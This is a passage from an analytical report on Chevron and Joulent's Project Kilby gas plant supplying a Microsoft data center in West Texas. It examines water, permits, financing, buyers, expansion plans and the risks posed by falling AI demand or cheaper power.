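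In the Midwest, Chevron would have to buy nearly all its fuel. It sold its gas fields in Appalachia, the nearest large producing region, in 2020. A Midwestern plant could still make money by charging Microsoft or another customer for capacity, but it would not help Chevron keep oil wells running when pipelines are full. Chevron would compete there mainly on its ability to manage a large project and get equipment, and independent power companies can do both.

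Empty land is easy to find in West Texas and the Rockies, but water may be harder to find. In October 2026, the groundwater district for Pecos County approved two wells for Project Horizon, a data center campus planned by the AI company Poolside. A separate data center's request for 970 acre-feet became a contested case, according to the Fort Stockton Pioneer's *Data center water demands take center stage at MPGCD meeting* (2026). If that is a yearly amount, as is usual for such permits, it equals about 870,000 gallons a day. Kilby's combined-cycle blocks could need six times as much if they used cooling towers. Air cooling would avoid most of this demand, so such disputes are more likely to raise the cost of another plant than to rule it out.

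### Permission to build

Texas currently favors developers that supply their own electricity. Gustavson told Blum that state officials had made this a condition for building data centers, and Kilby was exempt from Governor Abbott's freeze on grid connections. On the July call, Gustavson said that local stakeholders in West Texas had strongly supported the project. But a plant that has not yet applied for an air permit faces more political risk than Kilby, because the governor-elect has promised a new moratorium.

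In Indiana and Colorado, regulated utilities generally have the sole right to sell electricity to customers in their areas, so Chevron might have to sell through a utility or let the customer own the plant. Ohio and Illinois let customers choose their supplier, which would make Kilby's contract easier to copy there.

Local opposition has also become expensive. *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead* (Uko, 2026) reports that Amazon counted about 100 proposed bans on data centers and promised $1 billion for a community fund. Amazon wants fewer restrictions, so it has a reason to exaggerate the problem, but it would hardly promise that much money if it expected the opposition to fade by itself. Remote sites benefit from this opposition. Cantrell reports that Pacifico met officials in Brewster County in September about a project near Alpine similar to the one in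 Pecos County, so Chevron is not the only developer trying to repeat its first deal in the region.

### Finding another buyer like Microsoft

Few companies can convince a lender that they will pay more than $1 billion a year for 20 years. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta probably can. Amazon already has a West Texas project with another developer, and all three also buy power from utilities and independent producers.

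A younger AI company might sign more readily, but the plant's owners could rely less on its promise to pay. In the earlier illustration, a buyer that left after eight years would still owe the equivalent of $6.1 billion. Microsoft could pay that, but if a startup went bankrupt, the owners would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors and look for a new customer.

The financing for Matador's gas complex will test whether investors will accept more risk than Chevron has. According to Willkie (2026), a law firm's account of the deal, the investment company Hillcore and its partners will finance, build, own and operate about 2.6 GW, with no upfront spending by Fermi. At Kilby's reported cost of about $2,800 per kilowatt, this would cost about $7.3 billion. Hillcore Group manages a little over $6 billion, so it will need a lot of money from partners or lenders. They are likely to ask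 who will pay for the power.

### Plans for more plants

Joulent told Argus in June that it had about 25 GW of projects in development, in the Permian and elsewhere, and was talking to additional customers. On the July call, Gustavson said Chevron was in "advanced" discussions with existing and potential customers about further projects. The table lists the one contract separately from the proposals.

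| Plan | Size | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Project Kilby | 2.67 GW | 20-year contract with Microsoft |
| Expansion at Kilby | Not stated | No terms negotiated with Microsoft by 31 July |
| Chevron's other projects | Not stated | Discussions with customers |
| Joulent's other projects | About 25 GW, possibly including Kilby | Discussions with customers |

Joulent's 25 GW is more than nine times Kilby's capacity. At Kilby's cost per kilowatt, the plants would cost about $70 billion, or 40 times what National Grid Ventures has invested in Joulent. They would also need 65 large turbines in simple cycle, about 15 months of GE Vernova's entire planned production. Most proposed sites fail to find a customer or get a permit, so developers commonly work on many more than they expect to build, and the 25 GW is best read as the total for possible sites.

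Chevron has been more careful. According to De Lombaerde, Gustavson told the JPMorgan conference that investors would hear more if the company could "get to a returns equation that works". In July he said the company would hold later projects to the same financial requirements as Kilby. Chevron can wait for a good offer because oil and gas still provide nearly all its income. Joulent has no other business, so it has a stronger incentive to keep signing deals.

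### If demand for AI computing falls short

Microsoft is promising to pay for Kilby until about 2048, but its servers will probably last only five or six years. So it will have to decide three or four times during the contract whether to replace them.

The best evidence for lasting demand is how fast it has grown and how much customers have already ordered. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Microsoft has a $627 billion backlog of customer orders. Gustavson expects demand for power to exceed supply "for years", but he is selling power. Even if he is right, a few years of shortage would cover only a small part of the contract.

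Forecasts become unreliable well before 2048. The same laboratory expected American data centers to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, only five years past the latest data. The upper figure is nearly 80% higher than the lower one.

Efficiency is the strongest reason to doubt that electricity use will keep rising with computing. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centers did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 while using only 6% more electricity. Much of the saving came from moving work out of small, wasteful server rooms and into large data centers, a move companies cannot repeat, but chips and AI software are still improving. Individual projects can also disappoint. Blum reported that the Stargate campus was moving more slowly than planned, and Matador lost its first prospective tenant, though neither shows that total demand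 is falling.

If chips improve, Microsoft could fill the same 2 GW with faster servers and sell more computing, so Kilby would not necessarily sit idle. The take-or-pay terms also give Microsoft a reason to close other sites first, because turning off servers at a data center on the grid would usually save more than turning them off at Pecos, where the savings would be little more than the cost of fuel. Kilby could therefore stay busy through a moderate slump while Microsoft let leases elsewhere expire.

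In a severe slump, Microsoft would have to pay for power it did not need, but it would lose much more on the campus. If the servers cost $50 billion and lasted five years, they would cost $10 billion a year, about nine times the capacity payment in the illustration. This helps explain why Microsoft would accept a long power contract.

Chevron and Joulent have much less protection outside the contract. A developer that has reserved turbines for a second plant but has no customer could lose its deposits if demand fell. After the gas plant boom of the early 2000s, the power companies Mirant, NRG and Calpine all went bankrupt, in part because they had built or bought plants that depended on market prices. The owners of Kilby have avoided that mistake so far, but a developer rushing to repeat the project could make it.

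### If cheaper power arrives

In the illustration, Kilby's electricity would cost about $72 per megawatt-hour at full use, including gas at $3. The investment bank Lazard estimated in 2025 that electricity from new American solar farms with batteries cost $50 to $131 per megawatt-hour without subsidies. The cheapest farms cost less than Kilby, but the batteries at such farms typically last about four hours. A campus that runs all night would need far more storage, which would raise the price.

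Suppose that by the late 2030s a competitor could buy round-the-clock power for $50. Microsoft would be paying about $500 million a year more than the competitor for the same amount of electricity, and it could not save money by switching. Chevron and Joulent would keep their income until the contract ended. They would then own a 20-year-old gas plant and might have trouble finding another buyer, although in the illustration they would already have earned their full return.

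Competition may come first from the grid. In 2025, Texas regulators approved new extra-high-voltage lines into the Permian, which are planned to be finished around 2030. If they are finished on time, data centers in West Texas could get grid power more easily by the time a plant whose turbines arrive between 2031 and 2034 opens. The plant's customer would then have less reason to pay for a full set of spare generators or sign a 20-year contract.
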